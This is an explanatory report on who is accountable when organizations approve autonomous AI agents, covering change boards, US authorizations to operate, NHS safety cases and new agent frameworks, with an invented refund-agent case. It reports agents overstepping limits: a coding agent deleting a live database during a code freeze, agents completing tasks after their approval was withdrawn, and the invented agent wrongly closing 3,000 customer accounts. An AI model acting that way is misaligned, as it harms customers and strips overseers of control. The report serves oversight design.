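# Who is accountable when an organization signs off on deploying an autonomous AI agent

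## What a deployment sign-off is and who takes part

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that pursues a goal by choosing and taking actions itself, such as sending messages, changing records or spending money. Companies use agents to answer customers, write and run code, and screen job applicants. Before an agent starts work in an organization's live systems, it usually needs a sign-off, which is a recorded decision by someone with authority there that the deployment may go ahead. The signer is the person named in the record as approving the deployment. In a large company, the signature may follow a committee's review of the proposed change and come with a written acceptance of the residual risk, meaning the risk that remains after the planned safeguards are in place. In a small company, the sign-off may be a one-line email from a manager. If the agent later harms someone, the record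 becomes evidence of who decided what.

Many organizations now face the decision of whether to deploy an agent. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) cites a mid-2025 McKinsey survey of 1,993 companies in which 62% said they were at least experimenting with agents. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (Raji and Bashir, 2026) cites KPMG figures showing that deployment rose from 11% of organizations in the first quarter of 2025 to 42% in the third. Both sets of figures come from consulting firms, and Staufer and colleagues warn that such reports are prone to hype and conflicts of interest, though they accept that interest in agents has risen sharply.

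### Approving a range of actions

Raji and Bashir reviewed 21 peer-reviewed papers on governing agents and found that researchers had not settled on a definition of "agent" and that the term had no clear legal meaning as of the end of 2025. In their example, a generative AI tool can draft a travel itinerary, while an agent can also book the trip and keep it from clashing with other appointments. To decide which products belonged in their index of 30 prominent agents, Staufer and colleagues required that a system work with little oversight, pursue a broad goal through at least three uses of software tools without step-by-step direction, cope with vague instructions, and be able to change things outside the conversation. In practice, the last requirement meant write access to a computer.

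An agent with write access and vague instructions is hard to approve in the way conventional software is approved. A conventional refund program might refund any item that cost less than $100 and comes back within 30 days. An approver can read that rule, try cases on either side of the limits and know what the program will do with the rest. Such programs have bugs, but a case that passes once will normally pass again. An agent doing the same job reads the customer's message, looks up the order and picks a response, and two customers who word the same complaint differently may get different answers. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) treats this variability as inherent and, in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), advises running tests repeatedly and on varied data to catch rare behaviour. Such testing produces an error rate. The approver of an agent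 therefore authorizes a range of actions, with an estimate of how often the agent will choose badly within that range.

Two properties set the range, and IMDA treats them separately. Action-space is what the agent can do, given the tools it may use and its permissions on them. Autonomy is how much the agent decides for itself about how to reach the goal, which depends on its instructions and on how closely people are involved. A software-repair agent that can search every file but write to none has a lot of autonomy and a small action-space. A plainer name for action-space is permission scope, meaning the systems, data and actions the agent can reach, whatever its instructions. An agent told not to touch the customer database can still reach it unless its access is removed, and IMDA advises organizations to prefer removing access over relying on instructions.

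At Terminal 3, a Hong Kong data-privacy company, the approval for a payroll agent also sets its permission scope, according to the company's account in the IMDA framework. Before each monthly pay run, the human resources director issues the agent a digital credential that lists the employee records it may use, the contribution rates, the limits on expense claims and a ceiling on the total bank transfer. Hardware checks every action against those limits and blocks any that fall outside them. When the sign-off is a form or a meeting minute, nothing technical ties it to the permission scope, so anyone with administrator access can widen the scope without changing the approval on file.

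### The chain from developer to outsider

Several parties stand between the AI model and the person it may end up harming:

- The model developer trains the underlying AI model.
- The vendor builds an agent product on a model and sells it.
- The operator puts the agent to work in its own business. EU law and many US bills call it the deployer.
- The signer approves the deployment on the operator's behalf.
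- The user gives the agent requests or works with its output, and may be an employee or a customer.
- The outsider suffers harm from the agent and has no say in its deployment.

IMDA's version of the chain is longer, with separate roles for companies that supply platforms and tools. It also allows one party to hold more than one role. An organization that develops and runs its own agent is both maker and operator, and OpenAI is both model developer and vendor for ChatGPT Agent, which runs on OpenAI's own models. A shopper who asks an agent for a refund is a user, and if the agent wrongs her, she is also an outsider, because nobody asked her whether the shop should deploy it.

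Most agents come from more than one company. Nearly all of the 30 in the index depend on OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini models. HubSpot's Breeze, one of the 30, uses a model from OpenAI and lets a business assemble agents by filling in ready-made templates. The business chooses whether an agent must ask before acting. Asking is the default, but an agent that starts automatically when a record changes can run without asking. Staufer and colleagues call the resulting agent a joint product of platform and customer in which "neither fully controls or has visibility into the other's contribution". A business using Breeze cannot inspect the model, and HubSpot has no way to know in advance every business that will use Breeze.

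A signer at such a business has to decide with incomplete information. Staufer and colleagues found no published results from internal safety tests for 25 of the 30 agents, and no information on outside testing for 23. They looked only at public material, and a large customer may get more under contract, but many signers will still rely on their own tests and the vendor's assurances.

Work on the operator's side of the chain can be just as divided. The IMDA framework also includes PwC Singapore's account of an agent system that drafts internal reports. One person, the use case owner, is responsible for confirming that the use is appropriate and that human oversight is in place. A technology risk team advises on controls, a development team builds and monitors the system, and subject specialists approve each draft before anyone relies on it. Whoever signs off on a deployment like this depends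 on work by others that they may not be able to check.

Regulators tend to hold the deploying organization accountable. IMDA says organizations remain accountable for the actions of agents they deploy, and *Agentic Explainability at Scale* (2026) reports that regulators place responsibility on the deployer over the model vendor. Practitioners quoted in that paper find it hard to monitor every agent, and they fear agents that keep giving themselves tasks with no clear human owner to shut them off. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), no legal regime yet divides responsibility among all the parties, from the model provider to the human reviewer.

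### Four meanings of "responsible"

Asking who is responsible for an agent's mistake can mean asking who caused the harm, who had authority over the decision, who has to answer for it, or who has to pay. One person can fit all four descriptions, such as a sole trader who sets up an agent that overcharges a customer. In organizations, the descriptions usually apply to different people.

What caused a harm is a question of fact. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recounts a publicized trial of a coding platform in which the agent deleted a live database during a declared code freeze, a period when nobody is supposed to change anything. The agent's action caused the loss, but it was the vendor's chief executive, who had not run the command, who publicly called the event unacceptable.

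Authority over a decision is the power to allow it, limit it or stop it. Terminal 3's human resources director has that power over the payroll run. If the agent paid one employee twice, but the total stayed under the ceiling and the payment passed the hardware check, the director would have authorized the limits that allowed the mistake but would not have made it.

Accountability means having to explain and justify a decision to someone who can impose consequences. In Britain, Germany and the Netherlands, a minister must account to parliament for the work of civil servants, including work the minister never saw. A civil servant who makes an error may stay out of public view.

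Liability is a legal duty to pay for harm or bear a penalty. A motor insurer pays for a crash it neither caused nor could have prevented, but nobody asks it to justify the driving. Contracts can similarly shift the cost of an agent's mistakes. The law has its own rules on who owes money to an injured outsider, and they don't necessarily depend on who signed off.

### What makes a signature accountable

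The example of the minister comes from *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), in which the political scientist Mark Bovens complained that the word "accountability" had become a dustbin for good intentions. He defined it narrowly as a relationship in which an actor must explain and justify its conduct to a forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The actor can be a person or an organization, and the forum can be a superior, a court, an auditor, a parliament or a journalist. The consequences range from a fine to a gruelling appearance on television. Under Bovens's definition, a sanction must be possible but need not follow, because without that possibility the actor is only supplying information.

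Bovens wrote about the European Union, but his definition of accountability also works well as a test for sign-offs. A name on a form identifies an actor but doesn't show that anyone will question that person or that they could face consequences. Publishing the agent's activity logs isn't enough either, because transparency alone doesn't oblige any particular forum to examine them. Bovens also separates accountability from control, which he defines as having power over something. A spending limit on an agent is a form of control, and it works without anyone having to explain anything. His later paper, *Two Concepts of Accountability*, distinguishes accountability as a virtue from accountability as a mechanism. A company that describes its AI program as accountable is claiming the virtue, but the mechanism depends on whether its signer would ever have to appear before a forum.

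The agent itself is a poor candidate for the accountable actor. *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (2026) compares it to an autopilot or a medical device. People and organizations answer for how these are designed and used, and the organization absorbs the costs of a failure. The comparison assumes that somebody was in control, but *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) warns that a system which makes and carries out decisions without human intervention can break the link between control and responsibility. The philosopher Andreas Matthias had earlier named this worry the responsibility gap. As a learning system's behaviour comes to depend more on its training than on its designer's choices, it gets harder to blame any person fairly for what it does.

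The gap is real for single actions, since no signer picks the agent's reply to a particular customer. It is much smaller for the decision to deploy, because people at the operator controlled whether the agent ran, what it could access and which actions needed a human's approval. It is reasonable to require them to explain those choices even when nobody could have predicted the particular mistake.

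Those people can be hard to find. Bovens calls this the problem of many hands, in which so many people contribute to what an organization does that an outside forum cannot tell who did what. He lists four ways around it. The forum can hold to account the organization itself, the person at the top on behalf of everyone, any member for the whole organization's conduct, or each individual for their own contribution. Bovens judges the individual approach far more adequate morally because it matches the consequences to what each person did. It also requires the most detective work, which the forum can avoid by holding the organization to account. The person who signed off on a deployment may have contributed a lot, a little or nothing to the harm, so having their name is not enough to establish individual accountability, even though it can seem like an easy way to do so.

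### An invented case: the refund agent

A hypothetical retailer buys a refund agent from a vendor, which built it on another company's model. The retailer's operations director signs off on deploying it. In tests before launch, 0.5% of the agent's decisions were wrong, at an average loss of $60 each. At 40,000 requests a month, that comes to 200 errors and $12,000 in losses.

Three weeks later, an engineer at the retailer gives the agent the power to close customer accounts that it suspects of fraud, and no new review takes place. The agent then closes the accounts of 3,000 honest customers, whose claims total $1.8 million, an average of $600 each. At the rate of loss the director saw when signing, it would have taken twelve and a half years to reach that sum.

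In this invented case, the pre-launch tests correctly measured refund decisions, but an error rate for refunds doesn't measure how well the agent recognizes fraud. The agent's permissions later changed. IMDA lists changes to an agent's tools among the events that should trigger a new review, and that review would at least have brought the new permission to someone with the authority to refuse it.

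The retailer's records contain only one approval, and people could disagree about what it covered. If the director approved "the refund agent", the system that made the closures was running with the director's approval. If the director approved only refund decisions at a known error rate, nobody approved the closures, and the engineer may have exceeded the authority of the job. Does the director, the engineer, the retailer's chief executive or the vendor whose product could gain such a power have to explain the closures, and to whom? Must the retailer pay the full $1.8 million, or can it recover some of it from the vendor, the model developer or an insurer?

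## How change boards approve a deployment and what they miss in an agent

An AI agent's first deployment often goes through the procedure companies have long used to approve changes to live computer systems. Many IT departments take this procedure from ITIL, a body of guidance on running IT services. According to IT Process Maps' *Change Management*, ITIL defines a change as adding, altering or removing anything that might affect an IT service. Launching the invented retailer's refund agent and rewriting one line of its instructions both fit that definition. ITIL's newest edition, Version 5, keeps the practice under the name change enablement, according to ITSM.tools' *ITIL (Version 5)*.

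### From the request to the review

Suppose the invented retailer puts its refund agent through every step. The project manager first files a change request, also called a change ticket. ITU Online's *Change Management ITIL* recommends that a request state what is changing and why, who asked for it, the expected outcome, the system affected and the preferred time. It warns that a vague request leads to a vague review. The project manager writes that the agent will read order records, answer customers and issue refunds of up to $200 each, starting on a Tuesday morning.

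Somebody then sorts the request into one of ITIL's three types:

- A standard change is low-risk and follows a known procedure, so it has approval in advance. Atlassian, which sells software for managing changes, gives the example of replacing a failing router with an identical one.
- An emergency change has to happen as soon as possible, for instance to end an outage, and goes through a faster review.
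- A normal change is anything else, and goes through the whole process.

The sorting matters because standard changes skip individual review. Metro State's *Change Management*, a US university's guide, requires a standard change to have a defined trigger and tasks that are "well known, documented and proven". Nobody at the retailer has launched an agent before, so this launch is a normal change.

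Normal changes are often rated minor, significant or major, depending on their risk and impact. The reviewer looks at which other systems depend on the one being changed, what customers would notice and whether the timing is safe. The retailer rates the agent's deployment as major because the agent will pay out money with nobody watching each payment.

The team attaches its test evidence, which is the 0.5% error rate, and a rollback plan, which is to switch the agent off and send refund requests back to staff if the change goes wrong. Financial firms stressed the value of well-tested rollback plans in workshops for *Implementing Technology Change* (2021), a review by Britain's Financial Conduct Authority. But switching the agent off doesn't recover money it has already paid to the wrong people. A rollback plan for an agent also needs a way to find and correct the mistakes it has already made.

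The request then goes to the change advisory board (CAB), a committee that reviews proposed changes to live systems. Under ITIL 4, as Metro State's *Change Enablement* describes it, a designated change authority, not necessarily the board, makes the decision, and the board may advise on high-impact changes. For smaller changes, ITIL 4 encourages approval by colleagues or automated tests. At the retailer, the board recommends approval and the operations director signs.

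Afterwards, the team checks how the change went. The retailer does this two weeks after launch. The error rate is close to the one in testing, so the project manager closes the ticket. A week later, the engineer gives the agent the power to close accounts.

### Why auditors want a second person

Auditors look in particular for segregation of duties in this procedure. DORA's *State of DevOps 2019*, from a Google Cloud research program that surveys people who build and run software, describes this as the rule that someone other than the author must approve a change. Without it, an employee could write and release a fraudulent or mistaken change before anyone else saw it. DORA's examples of rules that require this separation include the payment card industry's security standard and the risk framework that US federal agencies use.

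Auditors can't reread every change, so they can compare the list of changes with the log of approvals and check that each change lists two different people. This gives a company a reason to keep an approval step even if it rarely blocks a change.

The rule doesn't require a committee. DORA recommends that a colleague review each change while the team is still developing it, with a log that records the author and the approver. As a backup, automatic limits can block a change even after the colleague approves it, for instance if it would raise computing costs above a set amount.

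### Evidence on whether boards prevent failures

The FCA collected figures from 23 financial firms on the more than one million changes they made to live systems in 2019. About 1.6% of the changes caused an incident, meaning an unplanned interruption to a service or a drop in its quality. The rate was higher for major changes, at 3.8% (2,600 incidents from nearly 68,000 changes). Change boards approved over 90% of the major changes they reviewed, and some rejected none all year. The FCA questioned whether such boards were much of a safeguard and suggested that many worked more like flight control, which would mean they coordinated changes more than they tested their safety.

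A 90% approval rate is weaker evidence against boards than it looks. If about 96 in 100 major changes would run without an incident, a board with perfect foresight would approve 96%. Teams may also fix or drop weak proposals before the meeting because they know the board will ask questions, and a count of rejections doesn't include those proposals. But the 2,600 incidents show that the boards lacked perfect foresight. Measuring their effect would require knowing how many rejected changes would have failed, and those changes never run.

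The higher failure rate of major changes doesn't show whether closer review helps. Firms scrutinize these changes more because they are riskier to begin with, and workshop participants blamed the failures on the changes' complexity and the difficulty of splitting them into smaller pieces. Emergency changes, which get a quicker review, caused a new incident only 1.5% of the time, but the FCA notes that an incident is often already open when an emergency change is made, which may hide new problems.

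DORA's 2019 report, by Forsgren, Humble and Frazelle, drew on six years of research and survey data from over 31,000 professionals. Respondents were 2.6 times more likely to be low performers if their organization required a board or senior manager to approve significant changes. The researchers found no evidence that formal approval was associated with fewer failed changes, but more approvals were associated with slower delivery and larger, less frequent releases, which are likely to be riskier. In an earlier analysis in *Accelerate*, Forsgren, Humble and Kim called outside approval "worse than having no change approval process at all" and also found no correlation between it and the share of changes that failed.

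The data don't support a verdict that strong. DORA ranks performance partly by speed, so a process that adds waiting time pushes a team towards the low group regardless of its effect on safety. Respondents also reported their own results. And the cause could run the other way, since DORA itself observes that organizations often respond to failed releases by adding approvals. If companies set up boards because their systems are fragile, and the boards reduce failures to an ordinary level, a survey will show no correlation between boards and failures.

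*The New Change Management*, a report from the technology research firm Forrester, offers a partial reply. It found that effective change management correlated strongly with system availability, but that sending every change to a board did not. It also pointed out that DORA had compared central approval with approval closer to the team, but had never tested having no process. However, people whose systems rarely fail will tend to call their process effective, which weakens Forrester's correlation as evidence.

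DORA and Forrester largely agree that sending every routine change to a board takes time and has no measured safety benefit. The value of board review is less settled for a rare decision, such as whether to let software pay refunds unattended. DORA's current guidance still gives boards a role in business decisions that need senior sign-off, such as trading speed to market against business risk. An agent's first deployment is such a decision. The retailer's board would do better to spend its hour on how much the agent can pay out and what it can access than on the wording of its replies.

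### What the approval covers

All of this research concerns ordinary software, where the operator usually chooses whether to install a new version. For an agent, the board approves a combination of model version, instructions, tools, data and permission scope. IMDA's list of components also includes memory and the protocols the agent uses to communicate with tools and other agents.

These parts can change separately, and different people control them. A manager at the operator can rewrite the instructions in plain English without changing any code. The memory may change every time the agent works. The vendor can add a tool or edit its own built-in instructions, and the model developer can replace the model. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, also includes learned skills and subagents (agents that the main agent puts to work) among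 the parts.

An approval can also go out of date when the agent hasn't changed. Shajari gives the example of a trading agent that its owner tested and approved for certain market conditions. If a severe disruption ends those conditions, the tests no longer show that the agent is safe to trade alone. The invented retailer could face a milder version of this problem after Christmas. If refund requests rise from 40,000 to 120,000 a month, the expected loss at the same error rate rises from the $12,000 the director accepted to $36,000.

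Changes by suppliers are especially easy to miss. Most firms in the FCA review didn't effectively track third parties' changes, and firms complained that suppliers often failed to announce them. Third parties accounted for 18% of the incidents that regulated firms reported to the FCA in 2019, and 22% of those came from a change the third party made. An operator that rents an agent faces this problem with both the vendor and the developer behind it.

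Guidelines issued in October 2026 by Singapore's central bank, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), nonetheless make financial institutions accountable for AI in their services even if a third party develops, operates or provides it, according to CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026). Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026) reports that they take effect in October 2027. MAS hasn't decided what more to ask of firms that use agents and plans to consult them in 2027, according to Tan's *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector* (2026). In the meantime, an operator that wants to retest after a model change needs the vendor to promise notice of such changes.

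Retesting takes more cases than people might expect. Suppose a new model doubles the refund agent's error rate from 0.5% to 1%, and the invented retailer retests the agent on 400 sample requests. On average, the new model will make four errors where the old one would make two. But about one time in four, it will make two or fewer, and the team will see no sign that it is worse. With 4,000 requests, the expected counts are 40 and 20, and the difference is hard to miss.

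### How the account-closing power got through

The engineer at the invented retailer didn't break the change procedure, because the company's list of standard changes includes giving an existing program access to an existing internal tool. Approving this in advance is reasonable for ordinary software, which doesn't use new access until a developer writes code to do so, and that code gets its own review.

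An agent can use new access without new code. The engineer connected the account-closing tool, added a sentence telling the agent to use it on the accounts of suspected fraudsters, and filed the ticket as a standard change. The board never saw the request, because the sorting step had sent it elsewhere.

A second person who checked only that the engineer had connected the right tool to the right program would have found nothing wrong. To catch the problem, they would have needed to ask what the agent might now do by itself, and an access form written for ordinary programs doesn't prompt that question. The retailer could fix its list of standard changes by excluding any new tool for an agent unless the tool is read-only.

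Even that exception would need care. A tool that only reads can still expose private data if the agent also writes to customers.

### Which changes should reopen approval

If every edit to an agent went back to the board, the retailer would face the delays DORA describes, and staff would start saving up edits and submitting them in larger batches, which are harder to review. The operator needs a rule for deciding which edits matter enough to go back to the board.

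Shajari distinguishes between valid evidence, which still holds up as evidence, and applicable evidence, which fits the agent's current state and circumstances. The refund tests remained valid after the engineer's change, but they didn't apply to closing accounts. Approval should reopen when the evidence behind it no longer applies, or when a change widens what the agent may do.

It is sometimes hard to recognize when a change widens an agent's powers. In Shajari's notation, *A* ⪯ *B* means that the set of powers *A* is no more permissive than *B* in any respect. Lowering the refund ceiling from $200 to $100 leaves the agent with powers that fit inside the old ones, so the change needs no new approval on that ground. But if the engineer also lets the agent close accounts in the same ticket, neither set of powers fits inside the other, and the agent isn't simply safer or more dangerous than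 before. A reviewer who let the lower ceiling make up for the new power would be accepting a risk nobody had measured in exchange for reducing another.

Applied to the invented refund agent, the rule gives these results:

| Change | Who makes it | Response |
|---|---|---|
| New wording for the greeting | Retailer's support team | Log it and rerun the automated tests |
| Refund ceiling falls to $100 | Retailer's finance team | Log it; the old approval covers it |
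| Refund ceiling rises to $500 | Retailer's finance team | Reopen approval, because each error can cost more |
| New model version | Vendor or model developer | Rerun the full launch tests; reopen approval if the results worsen |
| Access to payment card details | Retailer's engineer | Reopen approval, because a leak would do more harm |
| Power to close accounts | Retailer's engineer | Reopen approval and run new tests before the agent gets the power |
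| Requests triple after Christmas | Nobody | The director reviews the expected loss |

A written rule depends on somebody noticing the change. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes a technical alternative that ties the agent's credentials to a digital fingerprint of its configuration, including its instructions, model, tool list and memory. If any of these changes, the credentials stop working until someone authorizes the agent again. This method would have stopped the engineer's change at once. Applied literally, it would also stop the agent when someone corrected a comma in its instructions, and an agent whose memory changes as it works could need reauthorization throughout the day. Its designers recognize that the fingerprint of natural-language content has to be meaningful, which is hard to achieve.

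*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) would let an agent make further tool calls without asking again as long as they stay within what a person has already approved. Any expansion would need a separate request. The person deciding should see what the extra access would permit and whether a less intrusive option exists. The retailer's director could then have asked whether the agent needed to close accounts itself, since it could have flagged suspicious ones and left any closures to staff.

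Standards for agents have started to include change control but leave much of it to the company. One of them, AIUC-1, requires companies to document which changes need formal review or approval and to name an accountable lead for each, according to CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1*. The version LatticeFlow AI reproduces also requires testing before any listed change goes live. The retailer could meet both requirements with a list that left out new tools, and its engineer would still have skipped the review.

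The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company proposed a fuller record to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. The company certifies agents, so it has a commercial interest in more assessment. For high-risk deployments, the record would identify the system and its operating limits, the person accountable for the decision, and the changes that require a new assessment. Listing those changes at sign-off is practical because the director is thinking about the agent's limits that day, and the engineer who wants to change them three weeks later may never have read the test report.

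### When the agent makes the changes

Some agents restart servers, edit settings and release code, and each of those actions is a change under ITIL's definition. CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, noted that organizations increasingly build agents into mission-critical environments. Approving such an agent amounts to approving its future changes in advance, which ITIL allows only for standard changes, whose tasks must be documented and proven. An agent that works out its own steps doesn't meet that requirement.

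An operator can get around this by giving the agent a fixed list of standard changes and having it request approval for anything else. The list could include restarting a known service but not deleting a database, which IMDA gives as an example of a step that should wait for a human even when the agent does most of its work alone. The operator has to enforce the list by limiting the agent's actual access, since a code freeze alone didn't keep the coding agent from deleting a live database.

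Segregation of duties is also harder to apply when an agent writes the change. If a developer asks an agent for a fix and then approves the result, the log may show two names even though one person controlled the whole change. A second agent can review the first one's work, but if both run on the same model, they may miss the same mistakes. Approval by a different person preserves the purpose of the rule, but that person needs enough time to read the code, and agents can write code much faster than people can check it.

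Withdrawing an approval can be as hard as limiting it. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026) tested agents that were told to make a change only while their approval and its conditions still held. Partway through the task, the owner withdrew the approval or altered a condition. When nothing signalled this, every model still finished the job in most runs. In some of those runs, the agent had no way to find out that its approval was gone, so the result reflects the system's design more than disobedience. When the GPT model was given a tool for checking the status of its approval, it used the tool in 34 of 36 runs, and its unauthorized completions fell from 25 to 2.

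A status check still relies on the agent to make it. Shajari instead puts the check at the point where an action takes effect. Each approval records a version number, and the current number goes up whenever the agent's authority changes. If a trading agent queues an order under version 41 and its limits shrink before the order goes out, the system rejects the order because the current version is 42. Shajari tested the design only on simulated trading. At the retailer, the same check could stop account closures still queued when the director withdrew the agent's power to close accounts, but staff would have to reopen by hand any accounts the agent had already closed.

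## How an organization formally accepts the remaining risk

A change board can recommend that an agent go live, but somebody still has to decide, in writing, that the residual risk is worth taking. The US federal government has an unusually detailed procedure for this, called the authorization to operate, which every federal information system needs. The procedure is older than today's AI agents and deals with security and privacy, but it is still a useful model for approving an agent because it makes someone write down what is wrong with the system, who decided to tolerate it, and until when.

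### The US authorization to operate

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) sets out the rules in its *Risk Management Framework for Information Systems and Organizations*, whose second revision appeared in December 2018. The three most important roles are the system owner, who is responsible for the system; the control assessor, who tests whether its safeguards work; and the authorizing official, who decides whether it may run. The authorizing official is a senior manager who usually controls the budget or the operation that the system serves.

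The assessor tests the safeguards and reports the ones that fail. The owner may fix easy problems straight away and ask for a retest. The owner may also attach a rebuttal, but the original findings stay in the report. For the remaining problems, the owner writes a plan of action and milestones, which lists each planned fix with its resources and due date. The plan goes to the authorizing official with the assessor's report, the security and privacy plans and an executive summary.

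The official then decides which weaknesses the agency must fix before launch, which it may fix later, and which to accept. An accepted weakness doesn't have to be in the plan of fixes, but it stays in the assessor's report, and the agency has to keep watching for changes that would make it more dangerous.

The decision can be short. It records whether the system is authorized, the terms and conditions, an end date, and any events that should trigger an early review. The official can limit the number of users or the hours of use, demand extra logging, or authorize the system only for the duration of a live test. The official can also bring the end date forward if concerns grow, or rescind the authorization if the owner breaks its terms. If the official refuses to authorize a system that is already running, all activity on it has to stop.

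An agency with good enough monitoring can drop the authorization's end date and move to what NIST calls ongoing authorization. The official then reviews the monitoring results at set intervals, and immediately after certain events, to confirm that the risk is still acceptable. This suits an agent, whose parts can change every week, but only if the monitoring detects the changes that matter. NIST also requires a complete initial review before a system can switch to ongoing authorization.

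NIST also covers systems that one organization runs and another uses. An agency can rely on the provider's security file, but its own official has to read the file, ask for more information or safeguards if it falls short, and sign a separate acceptance called an authorization to use. The agency also has to make sure the provider will report significant changes. A company that rents an agent is in a similar position, but it may have much less to read, since most agents in the index by Staufer and colleagues had no published results from internal safety tests.

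### Why the assessor doesn't decide

The assessor measures how often the refund agent makes mistakes, and the authorizing official decides whether the retailer should accept 200 mistakes a month to answer customers faster. The official's decision is a business one, and the assessor has no special authority to make it.

Keeping the roles apart also protects the assessment from bias, since a manager with a launch date to meet has a reason to read an ambiguous test result generously. NIST wants assessors to be independent so that their findings are credible and the authorizing official gets objective information. It leaves the official to decide how independent they must be. For the same reason, owners can't alter the original findings.

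The authorizing official can delegate everything except the decision and the signature to a representative, who can coordinate the assessment and analyse the risk. In federal agencies, the official must be a government employee, because NIST classes the role as an inherently governmental function. Contractors can test a system and prepare the paperwork but can't accept its risk.

A private company has practical reasons to copy this rule. A contractor can't commit the client's budget to fixing a weakness, and may be gone when the weakness causes trouble. The vendor of the refund agent probably understands it better than anyone at the invented retailer, but gets paid when the retailer approves the deployment. The vendor can supply evidence for the decision without making it.

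The drawback of the split is that the official relies on tests that someone else chose and ran. If an executive summary gives a 0.5% error rate but doesn't mention that every test case was a refund, an honest official could approve the agent for a much wider range of tasks than anyone tested.

### Expired authorizations at OPM

The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which handles human resources for the US government, had this procedure but let many of its authorizations expire. At the time, major systems had to be reauthorized every three years. In the 2014 fiscal year, 21 OPM systems were due, and OPM failed to reauthorize 11 of them on time, according to the OPM Office of the Inspector General's *Federal Information Security Management Act Audit FY 2014* (2014). All 11, almost a quarter of the agency's 47 major systems, kept running, including one that belonged partly to the inspector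 general's office.

Two of the 11 were support systems that hosted more than 65% of the systems OPM operated itself, so a weakness in either could affect everything that ran on it. Two others belonged to the office responsible for background investigations for security clearances.

The auditors found that the offices that owned the systems started the process too late or didn't budget for the contractors they needed to finish it, and faced no consequences for missing the deadline. The inspector general recommended making valid authorizations part of system owners' performance standards, and asked OPM's director to consider shutting down systems that lacked one. OPM replied that it would keep its authorizations current and avoid interruptions to its operations. The assistant inspector general for audits later confirmed to a House committee that OPM had shut down none of the systems that lacked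 one (Esser, 2015, *Statement of Michael R. Esser*).

The threat of a shutdown was weak because OPM needed the systems. An approval's end date puts pressure on an owner only if the organization can manage without the system for a while. The invented retailer could still send refund requests back to staff, as its rollback plan provides. If it has cut those jobs a year later, it may be unable to let the agent's approval expire.

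By the time Esser testified, breaches at OPM had exposed the data of 22.1 million people, according to FedScoop's *Audit*. The missing authorizations may not have caused the breaches. In the following year's report, *Federal Information Security Modernization Act Audit FY 2015*, the OPM Office of the Inspector General acknowledged that even the most advanced network might not have been able to prevent the attack. It also accepted that a system without an authorization isn't necessarily insecure, but argued that the authorization process almost always turns up significant problems, and that an agency can't fix problems it doesn't know about.

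In April 2015, OPM's chief information officer extended every authorization that had expired or would expire by September 2016. This was arguably worse than missing deadlines, and it could have left up to 23 systems without a thorough assessment. Her office reasoned that OPM was rebuilding its network and every system would need a new authorization afterwards anyway. The inspector general pointed out that moving to the new network would take at least five more years, long enough for nearly two rounds of authorization. The office called the extension a risk-based decision, but the inspector general replied that it couldn't have been, because nobody had assessed the risks.

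OPM later ran a "sprint" to restore its authorizations. This produced the missing documents, but the assessors "did not have access to enough accurate and complete information", according to an audit quoted in GovCon Wire's *2 years after massive data breach OPM still has IT vulnerabilities* (2017). By the 2018 fiscal year, almost every major system had a valid authorization, but the inspector general still reported a significant deficiency in the authorization process, according to the OPM Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the U.S. Office of Personnel Management's Security Assessment and Authorization* (2020). The share of systems with a current authorization had become a poor indicator of whether anyone understood their risks.

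Signed repair plans did little to get repairs made at the U.S. Office of Personnel Management (OPM). In 2014, most OPM systems had planned repairs that were more than 120 days overdue. Anyone who approves an agent on condition that the team adds a safeguard next month could have the same problem, unless the approval expires at the end of that month.

### Separate safety cases for manufacturer and hospital

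England's National Health Service (NHS) splits the work differently, between the company that makes a health IT system and the organization that deploys it, such as a hospital. The standard DCB0129 sets out the manufacturer's duties and DCB0160 sets out the deploying organization's, both in versions published in 2018.

Each side has to produce its own safety case, an argument backed by evidence that the system is safe enough for a particular use and setting. Each keeps a hazard log, a running list of the ways the system could harm a patient and what has been done about each. Each also appoints a clinical safety officer, a registered clinician trained in risk management, who approves its safety case.

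The hospital can use the manufacturer's safety case as evidence, but can't adopt it as its own. Suppose a manufacturer shows that its prescribing software always displays a warning when a patient is allergic to a drug. The hospital still needs to check what the manufacturer can't test from its own offices: whether the hospital's old allergy records transferred correctly, whether the warning fits on the ward's screens, and whether nurses on a night shift see so many warnings that they dismiss them all.

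The same division would suit agents. A vendor can show how often its refund agent misreads a complaint, but only the retailer knows its own refund policy, its customers and the other systems the agent can reach. Even a flawless safety case from the vendor would not have prevented the account closures at the invented retailer, because the retailer's own engineer gave the agent the power to close accounts only after launch.

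The person who signs also differs. A federal authorizing official typically controls a budget and weighs risk against the agency's mission, while a clinical safety officer has a professional duty to patients and could lose the right to practise. That may make the clinical safety officer more cautious, although an employer that wants its new system running can pressure a clinician too.

### What newer guidance asks of agent approvals

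Singapore's framework for agentic AI, discussed earlier, came out at Davos on 22 January 2026. Raji and Bashir knew of no other formal framework written specifically for agents. The IMDA framework is voluntary and doesn't prescribe a standard sign-off form. It asks an organization to assess and limit an agent's risks before deployment, make identifiable people responsible for the agent, and decide in advance which steps need human approval.

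*AI Agents in Action*, a playbook the World Economic Forum wrote with the consulting firm Capgemini and published in May 2026, includes a form called the Agent Capability and Authorization Profile. The form has seven parts and records one agent's use in one workflow, so a company that uses the same agent for refunds and for hiring would need two.

The record names a deployment owner, who is accountable for what the agent does, and a risk owner, who approves the agent's authority. It classifies the agent's actions as permitted, conditional or prohibited. Actions with serious consequences go into a register that states whether they are reversible, who must approve them and whom to alert if something goes wrong. The record can also set spending caps. Before launch, the team must show that it can pause the agent, revoke its access and roll back its work.

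The playbook also limits an agent called by another agent to actions that both have permission to take. If the invented retailer had a shopping assistant without permission to pay refunds, the assistant couldn't get one paid by asking the refund agent.

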